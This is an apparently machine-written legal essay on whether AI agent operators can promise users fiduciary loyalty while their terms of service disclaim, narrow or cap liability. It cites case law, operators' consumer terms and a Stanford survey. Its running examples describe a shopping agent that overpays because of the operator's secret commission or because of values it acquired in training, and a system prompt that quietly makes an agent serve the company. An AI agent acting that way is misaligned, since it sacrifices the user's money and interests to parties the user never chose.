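# Can an AI operator promise fiduciary loyalty and disclaim liability for breaking it?

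## Loyalty, liability and the four ways to contract out

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks for a user, such as buying goods, booking travel or negotiating a price. Its operator is the company that offers it to users and contracts with them. Some operators train the model themselves, while others get it from a separate company, the model provider. Operators commonly tell users that the agent works for the user. Such a statement is a loyalty claim, whether it appears in an advertisement, a policy or the contract. The idea of loyalty comes from an old part of the law, which requires fiduciaries, such as trustees, lawyers and company directors, to act in another's interest within the scope of a role.

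Fiduciary obligations are demanding, and fiduciaries have long tried to soften them by contract. Operators do something similar when their terms of service put most of the risk of an agent's actions on the user. Whether an operator can keep both its promise of loyalty and these terms depends on what the terms remove. A contract can remove a duty, the liability for breaking it, or the means of enforcing that liability, and what remains of the obligation is different in each case.

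### Two examples

The $450 purchase is an expanded version of an example in *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), a paper by a computer scientist and a business law professor at Georgia Tech. A user asks a shopping agent for an item at less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys at $450 because the operator has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn about the cheaper offer. Suppose also that the deal earns the operator $20 a sale, and that the same thing happens a million times.

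In the simpler case, a user asks an agent to book a holiday and it books a non-refundable $3,000 trip for the wrong dates. Nobody paid the operator to steer the booking, and nothing in the agent's instructions favored one outcome over another. The mistake is honest but careless, since reading the dates back to the user would have caught it. Riedl and Desai call this sort of failure the "errant tool problem". One of their real cases is a shopping bot that spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs.

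### What a fiduciary owes

English law defines a fiduciary by what that person has undertaken to do. The UK Supreme Court set out the rule in *Hopcraft and another v Close Brothers Limited* (2025), a case about car dealers who arranged finance for their customers and took commission from the lenders. According to the court, a fiduciary has undertaken to act for someone else (the principal) in circumstances that call for "single-minded loyalty", to the exclusion of the fiduciary's own interests. A fiduciary therefore may not profit from the position or enter into a conflict of interest unless the principal gives fully informed consent, which requires knowing all the material facts. A vague warning that some commission might be paid is not enough.

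Neither trust nor dependence is enough to create a fiduciary duty. In *Hopcraft* the UK Supreme Court treated both as consequences of a fiduciary relationship rather than causes of one. The duty depends on whether a person expressly undertook to set their own interests aside, or behaved in such a way that a court should treat them as having done so. The car dealers had done neither. They were plainly trying to sell cars, and an offer to find a customer a good finance deal was not an offer to act altruistically. An operator that advertises its agent as working only for the user is arguably more likely to owe the duty, because the dealers had given no such assurance.

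American law reaches a similar result through the law of agency. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the US rules, defines agency as a fiduciary relationship that arises when a principal and an agent agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent who is sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and finds them for $9,000. The agent may not bill the principal for $10,000 and keep the difference, even though the principal was willing to pay that much. Likewise, if the operator in the $450 purchase owed the user loyalty, the user's willingness to pay up to $500 is no defense.

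### Loyalty and care

Fiduciaries usually owe a duty of care, which requires reasonable competence and diligence, and a duty of loyalty, which forbids putting their own interests, or a third party's, ahead of those of the person they serve. *The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), an essay from the US law firm ZwillGen, summarizes the two duties as doing the work well and doing it for the right reasons. A lawyer who misses a filing deadline may breach the duty of care, while one who conceals a conflict may breach the duty of loyalty. Likewise, the wrong-dates trip is a failure of care and the $450 purchase is a failure of loyalty, assuming in each case that someone owed the duty.

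Countries use the word "fiduciary" differently, which can affect what a disclaimer covers. American courts generally call both duties fiduciary, while English judges tend to keep the word for loyalty. In *Mothew (T/a Stapley and Co) v Bristol and West Building Society* (1996), Lord Justice Millett held that a servant who "loyally does his incompetent best" has not breached a fiduciary duty. The servant may still be liable for negligence. So a term that disclaims only "fiduciary duties" may not cover an English user's complaint about the wrong-dates trip.

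Good engineering does not guarantee loyalty. In the $450 purchase, the user got the right item within budget, and the software did what its operator had designed it to do. Riedl and Desai observe that such an agent is helpful and causes no apparent harm. Developers mostly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but Riedl and Desai argue that this training has not addressed conflicts between the user and the company that deploys the agent. Their later article, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026), again finds loyalty missing from computer science's account of agents and calls for developers to add it to alignment, the work of fitting a model's behavior to human values.

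An operator can make an agent disloyal with a single line of text. Operators add a system prompt, instructions that the user normally does not see, to each request to the model. Riedl and Desai cite the February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Specification, the company's description of how its models should behave, which ranked instructions from the platform and the developer above those from the user. In one of its examples, an assistant declines to discuss a competitor's product and offers the seller's own instead. That is unremarkable in a shop's own chatbot, but if a company gave the same instruction to an agent it offers as the user's shopper, the agent would be working partly for the company.

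Product liability law deals mainly with defects and safety, so it fits this situation badly. ZwillGen points out that a product can be safe, operate exactly as intended and still sacrifice the user's interest to profit. The firm considers stretching "defect" to cover conflicted design, but suspects this would be a weak substitute for a real duty of loyalty. That seems right for the $450 purchase, where the product favors the paying seller by design.

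Users also cannot easily see the problem for themselves. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) write in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, that Amazon does not tell users how its shopping agent weighs Amazon's own products, margins and advertising relationships against the alternatives. This is evidence that Amazon has an incentive to steer users, not that it does so. But a user who sees only the finished purchase has little means of telling whether steering took place.

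### Who could owe the duty

The software itself cannot. DeMott, who was the Restatement's Reporter and lead drafter, explains in *Agency Law in Cyberspace* that a legal agent has to be a person, meaning a human being or an organization that can hold rights and incur obligations. A computer program is only an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. When a program malfunctions, even in a way its designer did not anticipate, agency law treats the user as it would if any other tool had failed. The airline and hotel can therefore usually hold the user to the wrong-dates trip, and the user has to seek the $3,000 from somebody else.

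Suing the software would achieve little anyway. It has no assets to satisfy a judgment, as Genasci Smith and colleagues note, and it is not deterred by the threat of damages or prosecution, which helps to deter human agents from misconduct. The realistic defendants are the operator and the model provider, if that is a different company.

ZwillGen suggests attaching duties to whoever can control the risk. Model developers control a system's core behavior, while operators control its permissions, goals, monitoring and updates. In the $450 purchase, the operator made the deal with the seller and stood to gain from it, so the operator is the obvious party to hold responsible for the choice. Riedl and Desai also describe a variant in which the agent picks a more expensive seller because that seller has committed to ending animal cruelty, a cause that matches values the model acquired in training.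 Nobody took a commission, but the user still paid more than necessary to serve someone else's priorities. Riedl and Desai leave open whether the company that trained the model would be liable, though it might be if duties follow control.

Genasci Smith and colleagues would make both companies fiduciaries, but only for the task that the user has delegated. Their model is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, a US statute that makes a firm a fiduciary of a benefit plan only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. They use agency law as a template, but they do not think courts will impose the duty without legislation or regulation, because agency requires the principal to control the agent's actions and a user has no such control over an operator. Their doubt is well founded for agency, but it has less force under the test in *Hopcraft*, which depends on what a company undertook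 to do. An explicit claim of loyalty could at least help to show such an undertaking.

### Duty, liability and remedy

A duty is a rule about conduct. An operator that owes loyalty must not let its commission determine which seller the agent picks, and an operator that owes care must take reasonable steps to get the dates right. Liability is legal responsibility for breaking the rule. A remedy is what a court orders after finding someone liable.

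The law can separate a duty from liability for breaching it, though the two usually come together. In *New Enterprise Associates 14, L.P. v. Rich*, a decision of the Court of Chancery in Delaware, the US state whose company law governs many large American corporations, Laster (2023) explains a statute that lets a company's charter remove directors' personal liability for money damages when they breach the duty of care. A director who ignores that duty has still done wrong, and a court may still be able to order the director to stop, because the statute covers only money damages. The statute does not allow a charter to remove liability for breaches of loyalty.

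Remedies vary too, and those for disloyalty go beyond compensation. *Fiduciary duties under English law*, a guide by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, lists two main remedies. A disloyal fiduciary must compensate the principal for any loss and must also surrender any profit made from the breach, which lawyers call disgorgement. The fiduciary owes that profit even if the principal lost nothing. Courts call this strictness "prophylactic" because it is meant to keep fiduciaries from being tempted. In the $450 purchase, the user's loss is $25 and the operator's gain is $20, so the choice of remedy changes both the sum and what the user has to prove. The wrong-dates trip produced no secret profit, so the user can ask only for compensation.

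A finding that the operator owed the user loyalty can also make the seller liable. Under English law, someone who secretly pays a fiduciary while dealing with the principal commits the civil wrong of bribery, and the UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Hopcraft* that the victim can recover the amount of the bribe without proving loss. A seller that knew of the relationship and secretly paid the $20 could therefore owe the user $20, but only if the operator owed the user loyalty.

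### The four ways

**Denying the relationship.** A clause might read: "We provide a software tool and do not act as your agent, adviser or fiduciary." If it works, the operator never owed loyalty. It can keep the $20, and the user who paid $450 has no complaint about disloyalty. The clause has less effect on the wrong-dates trip, because a company can owe reasonable care under an ordinary contract without being a fiduciary. The denial also contradicts the loyalty claim more directly than any of the other clauses does.

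**Narrowing the duty or obtaining advance consent.** The operator accepts some obligation but narrows it with a term such as "When choosing between sellers, the agent may prefer those that pay us a commission, and you consent to this." If the consent is valid, the purchase at $450 breaches no duty. According to Laster, the traditional law of trusts and agency lets the parties limit the purpose of the relationship, give the fiduciary specific instructions, or authorize particular acts that would otherwise be disloyal, but they cannot remove the core of loyalty and still have a fiduciary relationship. A general release from all loyalty is therefore much more doubtful than permission for a described transaction. The duty of care can be narrowed in a similar way, for example by a term that makes the user responsible for checking every booking.

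**Excluding liability for breach.** An exculpation clause leaves the duty in place but excludes liability for breaching it. It might read, "We are not liable for any loss caused by the agent, including loss caused by our breach of a duty owed to you." Mondaq's *Recent developments in the law relating to trustee exoneration clauses* distinguishes clauses that reduce a trustee's duties or widen the trustee's powers, so that no breach occurs, from exoneration clauses, which excuse a breach that has occurred. An operator with an exculpation clause can truthfully say that it owes its users loyalty, even though it has arranged to pay nothing when it is disloyal. Trust law has had to decide how much liability a trustee can exclude before the arrangement is no longer a trust.

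**Limiting remedies or enforcement.** A clause of this kind might read, "Our total liability to you will not exceed $100, and you will bring any claim individually, in arbitration." The duty and the liability both survive, but the clause reduces the amount a user can recover or the practical chance of recovering it. For the wrong-dates trip, the cap turns a $3,000 loss into a $100 claim. The cap makes no difference to a single $450 purchase, where only $25 is at stake, but the requirement to claim individually matters a great deal because few people will start an arbitration over that amount.

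A promise not to sue only just belongs in this last group. Laster explains that such a promise is traditionally a decision not to use a right, whereas a release discharges the liability itself. He notes that the California Supreme Court rejects the distinction as artificial because the result for the claimant is the same. A user could make much the same argument about an operator that limits its liability to the fees the user has paid, since that cap is zero when the agent is free.

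## What AI operators promise and what their terms say

The four sample clauses above are hypothetical, but people accept terms much like them when they use ChatGPT, Claude or Copilot. The companies behind these products have also said publicly whose interests the products serve, but almost none of what they said appears in the contracts.

### The promises

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, promised in early 2026 to keep advertising out of conversations with Claude. *Claude is a space to think* says the company wants Claude to "act unambiguously in our users' interests". It promises that users will see no sponsored links beside their conversations and that advertisers will not influence Claude's responses. In Anthropic's example, a user mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without advertising would explore the possible causes, while one that depends on advertising would also have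 a reason to look for something to sell. The pledge was also good marketing. PPC Land's *Anthropic drops millions on Super Bowl ad savaging OpenAI's ChatGPT ad pivot* dates it to February 4, less than three weeks after OpenAI confirmed its own plans for ads.

Anthropic's statement covers agents as well as conversation. The company expects Claude to handle purchases and bookings from start to finish, and wants users rather than advertisers to initiate any dealings with third parties. If an advertiser initiates them, Anthropic reasons, the AI is working at least partly for someone else. The $450 purchase would pass this test because the user started the transaction. The operator's interest arose only when the agent chose between two sellers, but a commission on that choice would still break the wider promise to act in users' interests.

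OpenAI made a narrower promise. *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), which announced advertising in ChatGPT on January 16, 2026, states that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you" and that OpenAI puts user trust ahead of revenue. OpenAI planned to show labeled ads below answers to adults on the free tier and on Go, a subscription that costs $8 a month in the US. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) repeats the pledge and says OpenAI chooses ads by matching them to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the user's past interactions with ads. By August 2026, OpenAI had launched ads in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea.

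A specific promise like OpenAI's is useful because someone could prove it false, but it is also easy to evade. A shopping agent's choice of seller is an action rather than an answer, and a commission on a completed sale is not obviously an ad, so an operator could arguably make the $450 purchase without breaking the literal words. OpenAI also says it optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user, which comes closer to ruling out the purchase.

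Microsoft makes the plainest claim. In *Human-centered AI*, published on October 23, 2025, Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft's AI division, writes that the company's Copilot assistant "looks out for your interests" and calls Copilot a promise as well as a product. In terms of use that took effect the next day, Microsoft (2025) makes "no guarantees or promises about how Copilot will operate". It also warns that Copilot may include advertising and is "for entertainment purposes only". Microsoft has since confirmed that the entertainment line needs updating, according to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms claiming chatbot is for entertainment purposes*. Changing only that line would leave the disclaimer of guarantees and promises in place.

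### Missing from the contract

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for individual users in the US, contain nothing about advertising or the independence of answers. Their "entire agreement" clause makes the terms and any service-specific terms the whole contract, replacing any other agreement about the service. OpenAI could cite that clause against a user who argued that the advertising pledge was part of the contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect four months before the company's pledge, and the sections on using the service, subscriptions and liability include no commitment to stay free of ads or to put the user first.

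A company can more easily withdraw a promise that is not in its contract. OpenAI promises 30 days' notice before it changes its terms in a way that materially hurts users, but this does not cover principles announced on its website. Anthropic writes that if it needs to revisit its approach to advertising, it will be transparent about its reasons. That promise has some value, but a user could not rely on it to prevent a change.

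Under *Hopcraft*, fiduciary duty depends on what a person has undertaken to do, so the wording of these statements matters. Anthropic's sentence about users' interests begins with "We want", which expresses an aim, but its statement that Claude will remain free of ads is a firm commitment. Suleyman describes Copilot's concern for the user as a fact. A flat statement would help a user prove an undertaking of loyalty more than an aim would. But all of these announcements address the public, and a court might well read them as advertising rather than as an offer to take on a legal role. Consumer law offers a separate route, since it can penalize misleading claims wherever a company makes them.

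### The Stanford survey

In April 2026 Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, surveyed the consumer terms of four leading products: Claude, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative, a university project on AI agents that serve their users, commissioned the work. Greenwood collected the terms on April 19, along with any extra terms for paid subscriptions, and looked for clauses on agency, professional advice, warranties, user responsibility and liability. Each product then went into one of four categories, which Greenwood calls postures:

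- **Express disclaimer:** the terms deny that the company is the user's agent, partner or fiduciary, or call the parties independent contractors.
- **Implicit risk allocation:** the terms contain no such denial, but they leave the risk with the user through warnings, "as is" clauses and liability caps.
- **Silence:** the terms neither deny agency nor shift much risk.
- **Express acceptance:** the company takes on defined duties, such as loyalty, care or the disclosure of conflicts.

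All four products fell under implicit risk allocation. None of the companies had accepted a duty of loyalty in its consumer terms or denied being the user's agent. The Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative notes in a summary that paying for a subscription made no material difference to the result.

The contracts for business customers are more explicit. Under OpenAI's agreement for companies and developers, the two sides are independent contractors and "not legal partners or agents", and xAI's enterprise terms contain a similar clause. Greenwood's early drafts mistakenly classified ChatGPT's consumer terms as containing an express disclaimer, because search results had turned up the clause from the business agreement. The mistake is easy to make, so a general statement such as "AI companies disclaim agency" needs to be checked against the contract that governs the particular user. Some other consumer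 contracts do contain outright denials. Greenwood's example is Consumer Reports, the American product-testing organization, whose user agreement rules out any fiduciary relationship with its users.

Greenwood goes further than the survey supports in inferring that consumer AI terms prevent an agency relationship from forming, and so rule out the most natural basis for a fiduciary duty. Agency depends on what the two sides agreed, and neither a warning that output may be wrong nor a liability cap settles that. Such clauses are some evidence that the company did not mean to take on a fiduciary role, but weaker evidence than an outright denial. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) also treats the question as settled, writing that conversational AI currently owes its users no fiduciary duty. Greenwood's more cautious remark that existing law provides no settled answer seems more accurate.

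The survey is small and covers only general-purpose assistants. A company that builds a shopping agent on one of these models has its own contract with its users, and could offer them better or worse terms than the model provider does.

### The clauses

The table below lists the main terms for the four products in the survey and for Copilot. The entries for Gemini and Grok come from Greenwood's excerpts. Each cap is the larger of the two amounts shown.

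| Product and date of terms | Warranties | Warning about reliance | Responsibility for what the agent does | Liability cap | Denial of agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI, January 2026; service terms, November 2026) | None; "as is" | Not a sole source of truth or a substitute for professional advice | User responsible for actions and transactions | $100 or 12 months' fees | Only in business terms |
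| Claude (Anthropic, October 2025) | None; "as is" | User should independently confirm outputs and actions | User responsible for all actions | $100 or six months' fees | None found in consumer terms |
| Gemini (Google, May 2024; Greenwood) | None; "as is" | Not for medical, legal, financial or other professional advice | User responsible for what they do with their account | $200 or 12 months' fees | None found in consumer terms |
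| Grok (xAI, April 2026; Greenwood) | "As is" | May be inaccurate; not professional advice | User responsible for input and output | $100 or the amount paid | Only in business terms |
| Copilot (Microsoft, October 2025) | None | Not for important advice | User "solely responsible" | None in the Copilot terms; a separate services agreement also applies | None in the Copilot terms |

The biggest change since Greenwood's survey concerns agents. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which are part of the consumer contract and override the rest of it where they conflict, now include a section on "Dots and Agentic Features". ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms*, a record of changes to companies' terms, lists the section as new. It makes users responsible for what the agents do and share on their behalf, and for supervising them as the task and its possible consequences require. Users must also give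 suitable guidance on purchases, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to their bank or payment provider. Someone whose agent had booked the trip for the wrong dates would therefore start with the card company, and OpenAI could argue that the user should have reviewed the booking beforehand.

Microsoft's terms may have changed as well. According to Strategic Revenue, the services agreement that applies alongside the Copilot terms changed on September 30, 2026, to give more attention to Copilot and AI, though many of the changes looked like clarifications.

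Of the four ways of contracting out, these operators mostly skip denying the relationship and use the other three. They narrow the duty of care by telling users to check the agent's work, exclude liability, and cap whatever liability remains. One paragraph of Anthropic's contract excludes liability for damages of every kind, including direct losses, and the next limits total liability to $100 or six months' fees. The cap is presumably a fallback for places where the law does not allow the exclusion, since a fully effective exclusion would leave nothing to cap. OpenAI's milder exclusion covers indirect losses, lost profits and lost data, so a direct loss, such as the $25 overpaid in the $450 purchase, appears to be recoverable up to the cap.

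The terms also differ on claims by third parties. Anthropic and Microsoft require consumers to indemnify them, which means covering the company's costs if someone else brings a claim over the consumer's use of the service. Greenwood found a user indemnity in xAI's consumer terms too. OpenAI asks for an indemnity only from businesses and organizations. If a hotel sued over an agent's mistaken order, a Claude or Copilot user might have to pay the operator's legal bill as well as their own.

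The instruction to verify everything works badly for agents. A person can check a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but an agent may already have acted. Anthropic's advice to confirm the accuracy of actions independently doesn't help once Claude has paid for a non-refundable ticket. To check the $450 purchase, the user would have to search for the item again and find the $425 offer, which is the work they delegated.

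Some of the language that shifts risk to users could also help them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all say their products do things on the user's "behalf", and OpenAI's new section adds that the user decides what access, authority and instructions the agents receive. The Restatement defines agency as acting on someone's behalf and under their control. Operators can reply that the user controls the software and not the company, and that only the company can be a legal agent, which is probably right in most cases. But an operator that writes of authority and instructions when it assigns blame will find it a little harder to argue that it supplied a mere tool.

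OpenAI's terms require most disputes, except small claims, to go to arbitration instead of court, though users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account. Users may not join class actions. If 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers bring similar claims within 90 days of each other, the arbitration service groups the claims into batches of up to 50. Microsoft's services agreement also requires arbitration and bars class actions for people in the United States.

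### Terms in Europe

European users often agree to different terms. OpenAI has separate terms for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and Microsoft's arbitration clause applies only to people who live or have their main place of business in the United States. The version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) that took effect on September 28, 2025 names Anthropic Ireland, Limited as the user's counterparty.

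Anthropic's European terms may also bar commercial use and exclude liability for lost profit and lost business. A user quoted a provision to that effect, shown to European visitors, in lpcvoid's forum thread about Microsoft's entertainment clause. If this second-hand quotation is accurate, and a freelancer in Paris who pays for Claude Pro loses a client through an agent's mistake, the contract would forbid the freelancer's commercial use and also exclude liability for the lost business.

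In their American terms, OpenAI and Anthropic limit their liability only as far as the law permits, and they acknowledge that some places do not allow such limits. A user who reads the capitalized limits may therefore think they have fewer rights than they do.

### Is disloyalty a practical risk?

The contracts matter more because some operators clearly have a reason to favor others over their users. Microsoft reported in April 2025 that its search and news advertising revenue had risen 21% after it integrated Copilot, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft announces 12 features for Copilot in AI companion strategy*. This is evidence of a motive, but it does not show that Copilot steers anyone.

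In March 2026 OpenAI reported that ads in its trial had had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them. But these figures measure how users feel about ChatGPT. A user whose answer had been skewed toward an advertiser would usually not know it and would go on trusting the product. Comparing answers to the same questions with and without an interested advertiser would be a better test of OpenAI's pledge.

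Erickson worries that an assistant could put an advertiser ahead of a user who doesn't know the conflict exists. The paper is a conceptual argument without experiments. In one of its examples, a platform that has taken funding from payday lenders gives advice on small-business loans, and Erickson would have the assistant disclose the funding. Greenwood tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with instructions to act as a fiduciary. Only three of the 47 scenarios allowed a substantive test for conflicts of interest, and the model passed all three. This suggests that a model can follow a duty of loyalty when instructed to, but it is little evidence of how a model would behave if its system prompt favored a seller.

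Anthropic argues more broadly that even ads kept separate from the answers give a company a reason to keep people talking, and that companies that depend on advertising have tended to let it spread as their revenue targets come to rely on it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in making this argument, but the worry is reasonable. It applies at least as well to commissions, because an operator earns a commission only if the user buys from a seller that pays one.

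### The operators' case

One defensible reason for operators to limit their liability is that they cannot fully predict what their products will do. OpenAI attributes inaccurate output to the "probabilistic nature of machine learning", and Anthropic warns that actions may not be free of errors or work as the user intended. Testing cannot catch every error. Greenwood, who wants operators to accept more responsibility, agrees that limiting liability is standard commercial risk management and that full exposure under agency law might be commercially unworkable.

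Price is another reason for the limits. Anthropic calls its limits "essential" and says it would not offer the service on these terms without them. A ChatGPT Go subscriber in the US pays $96 a year, so refunding one $3,000 trip would use up more than 31 years of that person's fees. Many users pay nothing, and OpenAI argues that advertising helps fund the free and cheap tiers. But if one subscriber in a thousand lost $3,000 each year, full compensation would cost only $3 a year per subscriber. Whether operators could afford full compensation depends on how often agents make expensive mistakes and how much larger the worst losses are.

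Insurance could spread the cost, but open-ended liability is hard to insure. Insurers set prices from past losses, and AI agents that spend money have a short record. They may also make many errors at once, unlike human travel agents. A faulty update to a widely used model could cause agents to book the wrong dates for thousands of people in one afternoon. A cap on liability gives the insurer and the operator a maximum loss to plan for.

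Businesses that buy AI agents face much the same terms as consumers. *Agentic AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm Clifford Chance, warns that customers often bear the risk of an agent's actions even when they have configured it correctly. Suppliers commonly exclude liability for lost profits and lost data, which are among the losses a faulty agent is most likely to cause, and cap liability for other losses at the fees paid. The guide accepts that customers must often weigh a product's cost against a fair split of liability, but suggests that those who spend heavily can negotiate a better split. Consumers cannot negotiate in this way, and although a premium subscription may raise the cap, it did not change the kind of contract they got in Greenwood's survey.

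Greenwood also points to legal software, where suppliers often agree to act as a law firm's agent in a limited role, because the firm could otherwise risk the confidentiality of its clients' communications. So some software companies can accept defined duties when their customers insist.

The operators' arguments are also much stronger for breaches of care than for breaches of loyalty. Unpredictable software explains why a company might refuse to pay for the wrong-dates trip, but not for the $450 purchase, where the operator negotiated the commission, knew about it and could have told the user. Liability for that conduct also wouldn't be open-ended in the same way, since an operator can avoid it by declining the commission or getting the user's informed consent. An operator could exclude liability for honest mistakes and still accept it for undisclosed deals, but neither OpenAI's consumer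 terms nor Anthropic's liability clauses make that distinction.

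## Denying or narrowing the duty of loyalty

None of the four consumer contracts in Greenwood's survey denied outright that the company was the user's agent, though an operator could add such a denial. The denial would work if a duty of loyalty can come only from the contract. But if conduct can also create the duty, an operator that behaves like a loyal agent may owe it despite the contract's terms.

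### How the duty arises

Trustees, company directors, business partners and solicitors owe a duty of loyalty because of their role, whether or not anyone mentions it. Agents usually owe it too, though the UK Supreme Court noted in *Hopcraft* that the contract and the setting determine how far an agent's duty extends.

Outside those roles, the duty depends on an undertaking of loyalty. The test is objective, so a person can become a fiduciary without thinking about it. In one of the court's examples, a man managed land as the supposed agent of the owner's as yet unidentified heirs. In another, a prospective buyer applied for planning permission in the owners' names without telling them. Judges held both to an agent's duties because each had chosen to use an agent's power, even though neither had promised anyone loyalty.

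People rarely give such an undertaking in ordinary commerce. The court used the example of a wine waiter to show that helping a customer choose does not amount to a promise of loyalty. The waiter considers the diner's meal when recommending a bottle but works for the restaurant, and the diner knows it. A customer may also trust a plumber to do a good job without making the plumber a fiduciary.

Justice Mason of the High Court of Australia described the difference in a passage that the UK Supreme Court quotes at length. A fiduciary acts in a "representative" character, using a power or discretion that affects someone else's interests, and so has a special opportunity to abuse that power. The wine waiter has no such power, because the diner makes the choice. In the $450 purchase, the software makes the choice and spends the user's money. A company that buys things for people is therefore closer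 to a fiduciary than one that only recommends products.

### Four cases on contracts and loyalty

Mason's passage comes from *Hospital Products v United States Surgical* (1984). An American maker of surgical staplers appointed an Australian distributor, which secretly prepared to copy the products, ended the arrangement and sold its own versions in the same market. The manufacturer sued for breach of contract and also claimed that the distributor, as a fiduciary, should give up everything it had gained. Most of the judges held that the distributor was not a fiduciary because, although it had promised its best efforts to promote the staplers, it bought and resold them as an independent business with its own profit to make. So a promise to do one's best for someone is not necessarily a promise of loyalty.

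Mason would have found a limited fiduciary duty, but companies that deny the duty now rely on another part of his judgment. There he said that when a relationship is founded on a contract, any fiduciary duty must fit the contract's terms and cannot be "superimposed" in a way that changes the contract's intended effect. Later courts have widely adopted this rule. In a 2013 judgment excerpted on the legal database vLex's page for *Hospital Products Ltd v United States Surgical Corporation* (1984), an English commercial court held that the rule applies with particular force when both sides are substantial financial institutions dealing at arm's length. A customer using a shopping agent is in a very different position from those institutions.

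In *Kelly v Cooper* (1993), the contract narrowed the duty instead of excluding it. A homeowner in Bermuda hired estate agents who were also selling the house next door. The agents did not reveal that the homeowner's prospective buyer had already agreed to buy the neighboring house, a fact that might have justified a higher price. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for Bermuda, found no breach. Estate agents are known to act for competing sellers and could not do business otherwise, so the court read into the contract a term letting them do so and keep each client's information confidential.

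An AI operator could make good use of this reasoning when its users compete with each other. If 50 users ask their agents to buy the last 10 seats at a concert, the operator cannot put each of them first, and no user could reasonably expect it to. But *Kelly* is less helpful to the operator in the case of the $450 purchase, because an operator can run a shopping agent without taking secret commissions from sellers, for instance by charging a subscription.

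The clearest example of a company denying the relationship outright is the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Citigroup Global Markets Australia Pty Limited* (2007). Toll, a large public company, hired Citigroup to advise on its takeover of another company, Patrick. On August 19, 2005, the last trading day before Toll announced its bid, a trader in a separate part of the bank bought more than a million Patrick shares for Citigroup itself. The regulator argued that Citigroup had put its own interests in conflict with its client's. But under the engagement letter, Citigroup was acting as an independent contractor and expressly not as a fiduciary, and Justice Jacobson enforced that term.

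Jacobson did this while accepting that, without the denial, Citigroup's earlier dealings with Toll would have pointed strongly toward a fiduciary relationship. The bank had spent months courting Toll, had advised on the merits of the bid and the price, and had promised to back the deal "to the hilt". Its success fees ranged from A$10 million to A$18 million. In Jacobson's view, the law did not stop an investment bank from contracting out of a fiduciary role, and whether it should was a question for the legislature. The only likely limit the judgment suggests is that a fiduciary may be unable to exclude liability for fraud or deliberate dereliction of duty.

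The regulator had also argued that a company about to become a fiduciary needs the client's informed consent before it excludes that role by contract. Jacobson replied that a company cannot owe fiduciary obligations before it becomes a fiduciary. The answer would differ for someone in an established role, such as a solicitor, or someone who already owed the duty when the contract was signed. Solicitors Journal's *Contracting out conflict* treats the timing as a key question in the case, because an earlier fiduciary relationship would have required Citigroup to get Toll's fully informed consent. The regulator had expressly declined to argue that one existed.

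Operators should be careful about relying on *Citigroup*, because the regulator did not claim that anyone had misled Toll about the letter, or that the surrounding facts should affect how the court read the denial. Toll was also an expert in takeovers. Jacobson found that even if Citigroup had needed Toll's consent, Toll had implicitly consented, because its executive knew that the bank traded on its own account. A person who taps "accept" to start using a shopping agent has no comparable knowledge.

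The car dealers in *Hopcraft and another (Res) v Close Brothers Limited (App)* (2025) owed their customers no loyalty, even though they had no statement denying that duty to rely on. The UK Supreme Court's press summary of the judgment cites the dealers' obvious interest in making a sale, their lack of authority to commit the customer to a loan, and the fact that finding finance was part of selling the car and not a separate service.

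Those points would count against the operator in the $450 purchase, because shopping is the whole service, the agent commits the user to the purchase, and the user has no obvious reason to suspect a deal with the seller. A court might still not find a duty of loyalty, but the operator would need a better argument than the dealers had, and it would naturally point to a written denial of the duty.

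### The American rule on labels

American agency law gives such a denial less weight. Under section 1.02 of the *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency*, a relationship that has the elements of agency is agency, whatever the parties call it in their contract. The agent then owes a duty of loyalty.

Under this rule, an operator does not become a legal agent because the technology industry calls its product an agent, or stop being one because its terms call the product a tool. The phrase "independent contractor" also settles little, because lawyers and brokers are often both independent contractors and agents. Jacobson treated the phrase as evidence against a fiduciary role, so a court that followed the Restatement would probably have examined Citigroup's letter more closely.

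A contract can still affect whether the operator owes a duty of loyalty by changing what the operator does. If the software only lists offers, and the user picks one and pays, the operator could reasonably say that it provides a search tool. If the software picks the seller and pays without asking, that description is mostly a label. Courts in England and Australia also look at the whole context, so the difference is one of emphasis, but it matters most in the case that users are likely to bring, where a product behaves like a buyer's agent and the operator denies this in the small print.

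### Design as an undertaking

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that a company can take on a duty of loyalty by how it designs an assistant. Lange starts from three features of long-term use. First, the company has discretion over things that matter to the user's welfare, such as what the assistant remembers and when it intervenes. Second, the user cannot inspect those choices or protect themselves against them. Third, the user relies more on the company as they share information and build habits around the product.

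These features are not enough on their own. Lange points out that employers have a lot of discretion over their employees' welfare without being their fiduciaries. An undertaking makes the relationship fiduciary, and Lange finds one in the product. A company that builds an assistant for advice or companionship makes it attentive, constant and apparently concerned for the user, and so invites the user to rely on it in every conversation. According to Lange, fiduciary law typically treats such undertakings as binding even when the contract disavows them.

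Lange names three signs of a strong undertaking: what the company built the assistant for, how much personal information it encourages users to share, and how long it expects them to keep using it. A general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months, with custom instructions and stored personal details, would qualify. The company would then owe loyalty, care, good faith and candor. It would have to do more to satisfy those duties with a companion app than with a productivity tool.

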